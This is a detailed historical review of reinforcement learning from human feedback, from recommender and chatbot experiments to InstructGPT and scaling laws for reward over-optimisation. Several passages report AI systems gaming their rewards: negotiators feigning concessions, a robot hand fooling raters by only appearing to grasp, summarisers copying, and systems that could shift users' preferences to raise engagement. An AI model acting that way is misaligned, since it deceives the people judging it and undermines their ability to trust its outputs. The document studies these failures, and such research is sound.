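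Chaney and Stewart later helped run experiments of this kind on a site modelled on YouTube. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or politically slanted recommendations. The slant influenced what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. The sessions were brief, so the experiments could have missed slow changes.

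A study of X (formerly Twitter) suggests that switching an algorithm off is also a poor way to measure the effects it has already had. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned almost 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on some current issues, but those who switched away from it did not move back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing in the chronological feed. Neither switch significantly affected people's party loyalty or hostility to the other party.

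This is evidence that a recommender can change opinions. None of these experiments tested whether a system had learned to change opinions because doing so increased engagement, so that part of the argument still rests on simulations.

### Which preferences should count

Even if a recommender doesn't change what its users want, its designers must choose which of a user's wishes it serves. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user as two decision-makers, one impulsive and one that considers the longer term. Suppose the first video of an evening is worth 3 points more to someone than doing something else, and each further video is worth 1 point less than doing something else. If impulse keeps them watching after each video with probability 0.5, they watch one extra video on average and end up 2 points ahead. If the probability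 is 0.9, they watch nine extra on average and end up 6 points behind, although their watch time is five times as high.

More viewing can mean that videos have become better or harder to stop watching, and total watch time doesn't show which. A person who expects to have trouble stopping may delete the app, and their watch time then falls to zero. YouTube's surveys help because they collect considered judgements, but only from people who still use the site.

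*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extended the problem to AI systems in general. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a fixed reward function, but the paper makes the reward function part of the state, so an action can change how the person will judge later actions. Suppose someone wants to learn Spanish, but after a year of celebrity gossip wants only gossip. By the later preference, the year went well. But if only the original preference counted, a system could never help someone acquire a new interest, even one they would be glad of. The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds that each either allows undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious.

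Standard RLHF hides much of this incentive from the policy, which trains against a fixed reward model, one reply at a time, and so can't gain by changing the raters' tastes. Krueger and colleagues warned that any system trained on human feedback might improve its score by making people easier to satisfy. The builders of RLHF had reason to know of this danger, because one of those colleagues, Jan Leike, also worked on Christiano's 2017 method and on InstructGPT. A developer who retrains a chatbot on its users' reactions, or keeps whichever version brings more people back, adds a second layer of selection like the one in Krueger's experiment.

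## Chatbots and translation systems trained on ratings, 2016–2019

A recommender chooses among existing videos, so even a badly trained one shows real videos. A neural network that writes text picks one word at a time from a vocabulary of thousands, and most possible sequences are nonsense. Between 2016 and 2019, several groups trained such networks on rewards, some of which came from people's ratings and reactions. They found that a network trained on reward alone could stop writing normal language. One of their remedies, the KL penalty, became part of RLHF.

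### Negotiators that drifted from human language

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues taught neural networks to haggle in English over books, hats and balls. Each side had its own secret point values for the items, which added up to 10, and both sides got nothing if they failed to agree. The reward was the number of points scored, with no human judgement involved. But like many later rewards based on ratings, it did not require the network to write English.

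The team first trained a network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It wrote fluently but compromised too easily. They then had two copies negotiate with each other and used reinforcement learning to make messages that led to high scores more likely. When both copies learned, their messages diverged from human language, presumably because the networks were changing together and the messages only had to work between them.

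The researchers kept the language close to human language in two ways. They trained only one copy and froze the other, which remained suited to human-like messages. They also gave the learner one update based on the human dialogues after every four updates based on reward.

The resulting negotiator beat the frozen imitator by 7.1 points to 4.2. Against people it averaged 4.3 points, slightly less than the imitator's 4.7, because only 67% of its talks ended in a deal, compared with 77% for the imitator. Networks trained or programmed to pursue points tended to repeat the same demand in new words. This worked on the compliant imitator, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

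Networks that wrote fluent English could still be deceptive. Some of them asked for an item that was worth nothing to them, then gave it up later as if it were a concession. Nobody had programmed this tactic, and the updates on human dialogues did not prevent it.

### A chatbot that chose between ready-made replies

In September 2016 Amazon announced the Alexa Prize, a competition in which universities built chatbots for small talk. The universities released their chatbots to users of Amazon's Alexa voice assistant (*Conversational AI*, 2018). *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes MILABOT, the University of Montreal's entry.

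MILABOT contained 22 programs that could each propose a reply, from hand-written templates to neural networks. The team used human feedback only to train the part that chose among them. MILABOT therefore could not start producing gibberish as the negotiators had, but its reply could never be better than the best proposal.

To train the chatbot to choose a reply, the team showed workers on Mechanical Turk a conversation with four possible replies and asked them to rate each reply from 1 to 5 for appropriateness. The team then trained a neural network to predict the resulting 199,678 labels. The workers tended to overrate replies that would fit almost any conversation. Such replies are acceptable once but irritating when repeated, and workers who judged a single turn could not notice the repetition. The team corrected for this by hand, for example by counting every "excellent" as "good" for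 the four programs that produced most of these replies.

About 8% of the replies the network then selected were excellent by the workers' standard, more than twice the share with simple rules. But 46% were still poor or very poor.

MILABOT was meant to please Alexa users rather than the workers, so the team also trained what they called a reward model on Alexa users' scores. Users could rate a conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended. The model learned from 4,340 rated conversations to predict the final score at each turn. Its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with the real scores, and their mean squared error was 0.96, against 0.99 for always guessing the average. Serban and colleagues blame the small amount of data and the many other influences on a score, such as speech-recognition errors, the user's mood, or a single misunderstanding near the end. The data also left out users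 who quit without giving a score, who may have been the least satisfied.

The team had many labels for something it only partly cared about but only a few noisy scores for what it wanted, so it tried several ways of combining them. One method weighted recorded conversations by how likely the new policy was to make the same choices, as YouTube's recommender did, and gave no reward for a reply that the user answered negatively. Another trained the policy on simulated conversations assembled from recorded ones, with the predicted worker labels as the reward.

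In the semi-finals, the best version averaged a score of 3.15 out of 5 and 14.5 to 16 turns per conversation, both well above the average for all teams. Serban and colleagues took the length as a sign that users were engaged, but misunderstandings can also prolong a conversation, so the score is better evidence than the length.

### The KL penalty

Lewis and colleagues kept their negotiator's English normal by alternating between reward and imitation. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) built the restraint into the objective itself. The researchers started with a network trained on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. Its melodies were dull, and 63% of the notes belonged to passages that repeated one note excessively. The researchers wrote a reward based on rules from a composition textbook, such as staying in key and repeating short motifs. Because a few rules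 cannot define good music, they also kept a frozen copy of the original network and penalised the new one for moving away from it, so that it would retain what it had learned from the songs.

In the form that RLHF uses, the objective for each output is

total = reward − β × log( new probability / original probability )

The two probabilities are the ones the model in training and the frozen original assign to the same output, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.5 and a chatbot has two possible replies.

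| Reply | Reward | Log ratio | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

A log ratio of 3 means the new model is about 20 times as likely as the original to write reply A, compared with only about 1.2 times for reply B. Reply A has the higher reward but the lower total, so training now shifts probability from A to B.

The penalty does not forbid A. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both log ratios are 0 and A's total is the full 2.0. Training makes A more likely, which raises its penalty, and the process settles when all replies have the same total. At that point each reply's probability is proportional to

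original probability × exp( reward / β )

If the original model wrote A 10% of the time and B the other 90%, a β of 0.5 would raise A's share to about 36%, and a β of 0.1 to 99.7%. A reply that the original model would never write keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

The average log ratio over the new model's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The logarithm also keeps the numbers manageable for long texts. In the earlier 200-token example, the ratio of about 17,000 becomes a log ratio of about 9.8.

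The idea came from KL control, a branch of control theory that Jaques and colleagues trace to earlier work by Todorov, Kappen, Rawlik and others. Their contribution was to use a network trained on data as the fixed reference. They divided the reward by a constant, set to 0.5 for melodies, which is equivalent to multiplying the penalty by that constant.

With the penalty, excessive repetition almost disappeared, and listeners significantly preferred the new melodies to the original network's. When the team trained a network on the rules alone, the original network gave that network's notes an average probability of about 0.026, the same as for notes picked at random from the 38 options. The network trained on the rules alone had therefore lost nearly everything it had learned from real songs.

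A second experiment showed that the KL penalty offers little protection against an exploit that the original model is already likely to produce. The researchers used the same method to train a network to write chemical formulas as strings of letters, with a reward for valid, drug-like molecules. A network could get a high reward by writing long chains of carbon, "CCCCC…", so the researchers had to add further penalties by hand. Even then, the trained network tended to write simple molecules rich in carbon, and one measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. The KL penalty discourages outputs that the original network rarely produces, but carbon was already very common in that network's output, so writing more of it incurred little penalty.

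### Rewards from sentiment and laughter

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied the penalty to chatbots. They expected few users to press feedback buttons, so they looked for signs of enjoyment in what people typed. They put more than 40 chatbots online, collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies, and trained new chatbots on these logs alone. The reward combined six or so signals, including whether the user's next message was positive, how long the conversation lasted, how many words the user typed, and how often the user wrote "ha". It also rewarded the chatbot for asking questions, which the chatbot fully controlled.

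A chatbot that learns only from logs may overestimate the value of replies that the logs hardly cover, and then choose them. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao later analysed this risk for RLHF. The penalty keeps the chatbot close to ordinary conversation, which the logs are more likely to cover.

Without the penalty, a chatbot learned to ask a question and use the maximum of 30 tokens in every turn, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, it wrote plausible sentences and became more cheerful and polite. Users' average ratings on a seven-point scale rose from 2.36 to 3.24 for fluency and from 1.87 to 2.38 for quality.

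Those comparisons are with other reinforcement learning methods. The new chatbots drew more positive reactions than the model they had started from, but did not get better quality ratings. The penalty had mostly preserved what the starting model could do. Jaques and colleagues conclude that their signals did not fully capture what makes a conversation good.

The researchers also trained chatbots on one signal at a time. The chatbot that learned from users' sentiment received the best ratings, a total of 15.4 out of 35, while one that learned from upvotes and downvotes got 13.0. Users voted too rarely for the chatbot to learn much, even though they had been told about voting. The researchers concluded that implicit signals are the more practical way to learn preferences. The evidence is thin, since the margins of error overlap and the runner-up, at 14.7, was rewarded only for asking questions,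 which involves no human feedback.

Two months later, OpenAI used the KL penalty in an early application of RLHF to language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) credits both the music paper and the chatbot paper in the sentence that introduces the penalty. The penalty therefore counts as carried over, and this is one of the clearest documented links between RLHF and earlier work.

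OpenAI's team used the penalty to keep the model's outputs varied and close to the kind of text the reward model had been trained on, where its scores could be trusted. In some experiments, raters judged only the style of a continuation, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, the model produced strings of approving words such as "easily easily easily".

The right β is hard to choose in advance because two training runs with the same β can drift from the original model by very different amounts. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore set a target for the KL divergence and adjusted β automatically, raising it by up to 2% at a time when the model had drifted too far and lowering it when the model was too close to the original. One target was 10 for 24-token continuations, which means that each token the trained model generated was typically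 about 1.5 times as likely as under the original model.

### Star ratings that taught nothing

Translation looked like a good use for ratings because training a translation system normally requires expensive professional translations, whereas any bilingual user can say whether a sentence reads well. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, called translation a natural problem for "reinforcement learning from human feedback", years before that phrase became the name of a method. They simulated human ratings by making an automatic quality score coarser, varying it from one occasion to the next, and skewing it towards harshness or leniency. Their algorithm improved translations despite this noise.

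Ratings from real users turned out to be a poor measure of translation quality. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) used 148,000 star ratings that eBay users had given to Spanish translations of about 69,000 English product titles. Half of the titles had the full five stars. Three bilingual experts then rated 1,000 of the same translations. Their average ratings had no correlation with the users' (−0.05), and the experts barely agreed with one another. For example, users had given one star to a translated title for bean seeds that the experts rated at 4.7.

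Users had no instructions on what the stars meant and may have been rating something else, such as the product, its photograph or their experience with the seller.

The researchers used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one, to measure the effect of training. The starting system scored 28.4. It scored 28.2 after training on the star ratings, and the same after training on those ratings shuffled at random. A second method added a learned model of the ratings. This raised the predicted ratings but left BLEU at 28.4, because the model's predicted ratings were too high for translations with serious faults.

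Ignoring the star ratings worked much better. Training the new system to imitate the logged translations, which came from eBay's own, better adapted system, raised its score to 34.5. Using only the five-star translations gave 34.4, and using a random selection of the same size gave 34.2, but the difference between these two was not statistically significant.

The team did find a useful signal in eBay's search engine. When a Spanish speaker searched for a product, the site translated the query, found English listings and showed their titles in Spanish. If the user clicked on a title, the researchers rewarded each word in it that also appeared in the user's query. A shopper who typed "candado" would presumably rather see that word than "cerradura", another word for a lock. Compared with imitation alone, this training raised the match with users' queries from 63% to 68% and improved BLEU very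 slightly. The better match is unsurprising, since the reward measured almost the same thing, but it did not make the translations worse overall.

According to Kreutzer and colleagues, a system trained only on this reward would have learned to write titles containing only the words of the query. Like Lewis's team, they prevented this by combining the reward with imitation.

### Ratings against comparisons

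In a separate experiment the same year as the eBay study, Kreutzer found little support for the idea that people cannot rate text reliably and should compare two texts instead. The eBay result might suggest this idea, and many accounts of RLHF, including the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues, give it as a reason for using comparisons.

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler collected two kinds of human feedback on 400 pairs of English translations of German sentences from TED talks. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and 14 others chose the better translation in each pair or said they had no preference. Some items were repeated to test whether each person answered consistently. The researchers then trained a reward model on each kind of feedback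 and used each model to train a translation system.

| Measure | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, after adjusting for each rater's use of the scale | 0.28 | Not possible |
| Raters' agreement with their own earlier judgement | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Correlation of the reward model with closeness to a human translation | 0.22 | 0.13 |
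| BLEU after training (27.0 before) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement between raters was about equally low on both tasks. Raters were more consistent with themselves when comparing translations, but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant. They also found comparing slightly easier, though it was hard when both translations were bad in similar ways.

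The adjustment is the same one PARADISE made to its measurements, but applied to each person's ratings, so that a harsh rater's 3 can count as much as a lenient rater's 4. It requires knowing who gave each rating and having enough ratings from each person, so a site whose visitors each rate only one or two titles can't use it.

Kreutzer and colleagues attribute the better reward model to the more reliable feedback, but another of their results suggests a different explanation. When a computer generated both kinds of feedback from the same automatic quality scores, ratings again produced the better reward model, by 0.26 to 0.13, so human reliability cannot explain that result. Ratings probably did better because they contain more information, which would also explain the advantage of graded over strictly binary comparisons that *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* reports.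 The experiment used few raters and one kind of text, so it does not prove that ratings are better in general, but it does show that comparisons are not always better.

OpenAI's team made the opposite choice, comparisons over scores, for practical reasons. Ziegler and colleagues had first asked their paid raters for scores from 1 to 10. Two good raters often used the scale differently. Many scores clustered around 7 and 8, so a careless worker could pass the quality checks by always giving a typical number. The scores also drifted during training, as raters adjusted to the model's changing output. The trainers of the virtual dog had adjusted in the same way, which is good evidence that the effect isn't limited to training animals. Comparisons avoid this drift. In tests on artificial tasks, the team also found comparisons almost as useful as scores, which suggests that switching lost little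 information.

A 2020 review of the translation experiments, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, says that researchers had advertised comparisons for language models without evaluating their reliability. That is a little harsh on Ziegler's team, which did measure how often raters agreed. When asked to pick the best of four texts, two raters made the same choice 38% of the time for positive style and 46% of the time for summaries, compared with 25% expected by chance. With the correction for chance that PARADISE used, these figures become 0.17 and 0.28, about as low as the agreement among Kreutzer's students. Two of the researchers themselves reached only about 0.5. Comparing texts had removed the problem of scales, but people still disagreed about which text was better.

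The choice between ratings and comparisons also depends on who gives the feedback. A paid rater can read several versions of the same text, but a user of a translation service or chatbot normally sees only one answer. A developer who wants to learn from ordinary users therefore often has to work with judgements of single answers, or with what users do next.

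## From comparing robot movements to training language models, 2011–2022

OpenAI switched from scores to comparisons in 2019 because its raters used the scale differently. Other reinforcement learning researchers had turned to comparisons in 2011.

### Comparisons with hand-picked features

Two groups published this idea in 2011. In *Preference-based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had a robot demonstrate a behaviour and asked a person to rank it against earlier ones. They fitted a model to these rankings and used it to choose the robot's next demonstration. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues compared single actions. Their system tried each action available in a situation, followed its current policy from there, and learned which action had led to the preferable result. One of their examples was cancer treatment, where a designer who writes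 a numerical reward has to decide how many points to deduct for a patient's death.

In 2012 Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli described a method in which a person compares short stretches of behaviour. They assumed the person has an ideal policy in mind and prefers whichever stretch comes closer to it. Their experiments simulated the person's answers.

These methods differ in what they learn. According to the 2019 survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Wilson's method learns a policy directly, one by Fürnkranz's group learns a model of preferences, and Akrour's later work learns a reward function. Developers of language models still choose between learning a policy directly, as in DPO, and learning a reward function, as in standard RLHF.

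Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, taught robots how to carry objects. The robot proposed several paths for its arm, and the user moved a better one up the list or adjusted a point on a path. The result did not have to be the best path, only better than the robot's first choice. The robot scored paths by a weighted sum of features and updated the weights after each improvement:

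change in weights = features of the improved path − features of the proposed path

Suppose one feature counts the seconds a knife spends near a person. If the proposed path scores 3 and the improved path scores 1, the feature's weight falls by 2, and the robot becomes less likely to choose paths that bring knives close to people. Joachims, one of the researchers, had used search users' choices in a similar way in 2002.

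Each comparison takes a person's time, so Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, computed which two paths would be most informative to ask about. Their system kept a set of possible weights that a person might give to features of a simulated car's driving. Suppose 100 settings of the weights remain plausible. If 95 of them favour path A over path B, the likely answer rules out only five. If 50 favour each path, either answer rules out about half. The system looked for pairs that split the plausible settings evenly, and it allowed for mistaken answers.

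### Backflips from 900 comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied the approach to neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). The continuous tasks in Akrour's experiments had four degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, and relied on features that the researchers had written by hand. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, and agents that learned Atari games from the screen.

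1. The agent acted in its simulated world, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its policy to increase the predicted reward.
2. The software cut clips of one to two seconds from the agent's behaviour and chose pairs to show to a person.
3. The person picked the better clip, called them equal, or said that they could not compare them. The software discarded answers of the last kind.
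4. Several reward models, usually three, trained on the comparisons collected so far. The agent's reward was the average of their predictions, after the software had put them on the same scale.

A clip's score was the sum of the rewards predicted for its individual moments. The Bradley–Terry formula converted the difference between two clips' scores into the probability that a person would prefer one to the other, adjusted on the assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time. If a clip scores one point more than the other, the adjustment lowers its probability of being preferred from 73% to 0.9 × 73% + 5%, or about 71%. The adjusted probability never exceeds 95%, however far apart the scores are, which limits the effect of one careless answer.

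Each reward model trained on a different random sample of the comparisons, so their predictions differed where evidence was scarce. The software drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed human raters those on which the predictions differed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

The team tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, hiding each task's true reward from the agents. With 700 comparisons from people, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. The team also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which are hard to write a reward for. The researchers made 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat.

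The method often failed when the reward models learned only from comparisons made at the start of training. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so they repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward models had captured only part of the true reward, and the agents' behaviour had moved away from the clips used to train those models. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

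Christiano and colleagues also removed most of the natural endings from the tasks. If an attempt ends when a robot falls over, the agent can learn something about the task without any feedback. Knox and Stone had found that agents trained with TAMER could avoid finishing a task, and removing the endings also removed the usual reason to do so. Christiano and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Knox and Stone on that problem, but only as a description of TAMER, so there is no sign that it influenced this decision.

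"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of human labour at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already similar, the paper reported diminishing returns from further reducing the number of comparisons.

### Summaries that mostly copied

Three members of that team, Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, then worked with Ziegler and colleagues on text. This time the policy started as GPT-2, a language model that could already write passable English. Raters saw four texts and picked the best.

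Five thousand choices were enough to train the model to continue a story cheerfully or with vivid description. Raters preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description, and 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement. It made no difference whether people judged only the original model's text, before training, or kept judging new text as the model changed, so the failure seen in Pong did not recur.

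Summarization was harder, and the team collected 60,000 choices and retrained the reward model 19 times during the run. Fresh feedback now seemed to help. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to those of a model trained on fixed data by 64% to 36% for Reddit posts and 65% to 35% for news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the original 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles.

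Raters preferred these copied summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. They liked the first three sentences of the original even better. Copying has an advantage because copied sentences are usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, they found that 26 of the copying model's were accurate for Reddit and 29 for news. For a model trained on human-written summaries, which paraphrased more, the counts were 8 and 19.

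The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a rater can work quickly by just checking for copied sentences. Ziegler and colleagues say they missed this because live data collection made quality control harder. By the time they identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. Live collection also made the software complicated and its errors hard to trace. They recommended working in batches, keeping the reward model fixed during each round of training and collecting new comparisons between rounds.

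In another run, a programming error reversed the reward. Raters had instructions to give low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested giving raters a way to stop a run, like the cord Toyota's factory workers can pull to halt the production line.

### Raters trained to agree with researchers

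Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to Reddit summaries with larger models and adopted batched data collection. They gave raters paid training, answered their questions in a shared chat room, discussed disagreements on video calls, and dismissed the worst performers. Raters wrote down what each of two summaries seemed to mean before reading the post and comparing them, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post.

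The researchers decided what counted as a good summary. Raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time on a set of difficult pairs of summaries, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Holding raters to the researchers' standard solved the problem of careless raters, but it also meant they applied that standard more than their own.

People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time. A 6.7-billion-parameter model, also trained on feedback, won about 65% of comparisons after an adjustment for length, which was needed because the reward model gave higher scores to long summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but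 the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

The team also varied how hard it trained the policy against an early reward model. Light training improved the summaries, but as training got heavier, people liked them less and less, while the reward model predicted the opposite. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

### InstructGPT

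*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, extended the method from summaries to almost any written request. Most of the requests came from OpenAI's customers, but contractors judged the answers and had to guess what the customer wanted. By contrast, callers to the telephone systems rated their own calls.

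The contractors had passed a test of how well they recognised sensitive content and how closely their rankings matched the researchers'. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, which had not taken the test and supplied no training data, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 about as often as the first group had. This suggests the model had learned more than the first group's particular preferences. But both groups came from the same suppliers, and Ouyang and colleagues do not present their raters as representative of everyone who would use the model.

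Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. In tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The reinforcement learning took less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3's original training.

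Training on human feedback also made the model worse at some standard tests, such as answering questions about a passage. A stronger KL penalty did not fully fix this, but mixing in further training on ordinary text worked better. Lewis and colleagues had used a similar method in 2017, alternating reward training with imitation to preserve their negotiation model's English. Ouyang and colleagues do not cite them, so the later method counts as a rediscovery.

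The model also learned to express uncertainty, because raters were told to reward humility about what one can know. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unknown factors to predict the result.

Between 2017 and 2022 the judges, the amount of feedback and its timing had all changed.

| Work | Who judged | How much | When |
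|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Contractors, or the researchers for new behaviours such as the backflip | 700 comparisons per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game | Throughout training |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Freelancers hired through the labelling company Scale AI | Up to 60,000 choices among four texts | Before or throughout training, depending on the experiment |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Contractors trained to agree with the researchers | 64,832 comparisons | In batches between rounds of training |
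| Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 contractors who had passed a test | Rankings of four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts | Mostly before reinforcement learning |

### Measuring over-optimisation

The decline in the Reddit summaries is an example of over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the reward model's score while the real quality falls. Measuring this precisely would take a great many human judgements, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true quality. The large model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and tracked how the large model's scores changed.

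They did this in two ways. Best-of-n sampling writes n answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. The other way was reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in true quality followed these formulas:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the gain from best-of-n is 0.8 at d = 1, peaks at 1.25 at d = 2.5 (picking the best of about 1,400 answers), and falls to zero at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

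Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. In these experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early, and did not produce better answers at a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

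The formula also gives an estimate of what fresh feedback is worth. Suppose developers divide the training into k rounds and fit a new reward model before each one. If every round covers a distance of d/k with the same α and β, and the distances add up, the total gain becomes

gain = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

With α at 1, β at 0.4 and d at 4, the gain is 1.78 with one round and 2.89 with two. Gao and colleagues did not test those assumptions, and the advantage can't grow indefinitely as the rounds get shorter.

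Methods that fit the language model directly to comparisons have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also describes these methods well when another AI model judges quality. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a policy can usefully move for a given number of comparisons. In their simplified model, the gain in quality can't exceed

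σ × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread in the quality of possible answers, and p the chance that an answer is relevant to a new prompt. If p is 1%, 10,000 comparisons can support a divergence of about 5.3 and a million about 9.9, so a hundred times as much data less than doubles the ceiling. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape explained 97 to 99% of the variation.

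The proof assumes that developers choose which answers to compare without knowing anything about their quality. It therefore doesn't apply to methods that pick new comparisons as the model improves, such as the one Asghari and colleagues tested.

Both experiments leave out the mistakes that human raters make, because the stand-in for those raters is right by definition. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand from the 2017 project that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. The people watching were fooled and rewarded it, so a perfect model of their judgements would have rewarded it too.

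### What the four papers cite

The reference lists of the papers in the table show which earlier work the researchers knew and what they used it for. The clearest link is to preference-based reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm takes the same basic approach as Akrour's 2012 and 2014 papers, and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson's, so both ideas count as carried over.

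They also cite TAMER and COACH, but mainly to explain why they took a different approach. COACH learned only while a trainer was giving feedback, which is impractical for an Atari game that takes thousands of hours of play to learn, and they considered TAMER's tasks much simpler than their own. They cite neither Jain's work nor Sadigh's, which appeared at about the same time as theirs. None of the three later papers cites TAMER or COACH, though Stiennon and colleagues cite a 2019 robotics study as an earlier case of over-optimisation.

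All four reference lists include dialogue research. Christiano and colleagues cite the study by Sugiyama and colleagues. They also thank Olivier Pietquin, who had long worked on dialogue systems that learn, for reading a draft. Ziegler and colleagues took the KL penalty from Jaques and colleagues, and mention a 2016 dialogue study in which batches of feedback worked about as well as live feedback. Ouyang and colleagues name work on chatbots and translation among the influences on RLHF. But none of the four papers cites PARADISE, NJFun or the Cambridge telephone systems, so none mentions the finding that callers mistook a competent system's failures for successes.

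These papers cite little research on search or recommendation. Christiano and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues cite none, and Ziegler and colleagues cite one paper on recommending products, as the source of some Amazon reviews. Stiennon and colleagues, however, write that research on ranking search results had developed their approach to reward modelling, and they cite two of Joachims's papers on clicks. One is the eye-tracking study, which they cite as an example of learning from clicks, not for its findings about the order of results. They also mention YouTube's 2016 paper when they warn that simple targets can promote click-bait.

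By their own account, the reward model came from search. Christiano and colleagues had designed the first version three years before that account, and traced it to work by Akrour and by Bradley and Terry. The two lines of work probably arrived at similar mathematics separately.

### Why some of it was dropped

The separation between research communities can explain why RLHF's developers overlooked some findings. Anyone who had read the Cambridge papers would have had good reason to check whether raters judged success correctly. Lambert and colleagues argue more broadly that RLHF combined several fields, and that assumptions inherited from earlier technologies can become blind spots. They also note that the RLHF literature seldom mentions inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer a reward from someone's behaviour, although the two problems are closely related.

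But separation can't explain why developers dropped ideas they had used themselves. Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed in 2017 that fixed feedback could fail, yet the two later co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, which relied mostly on comparisons collected in advance.

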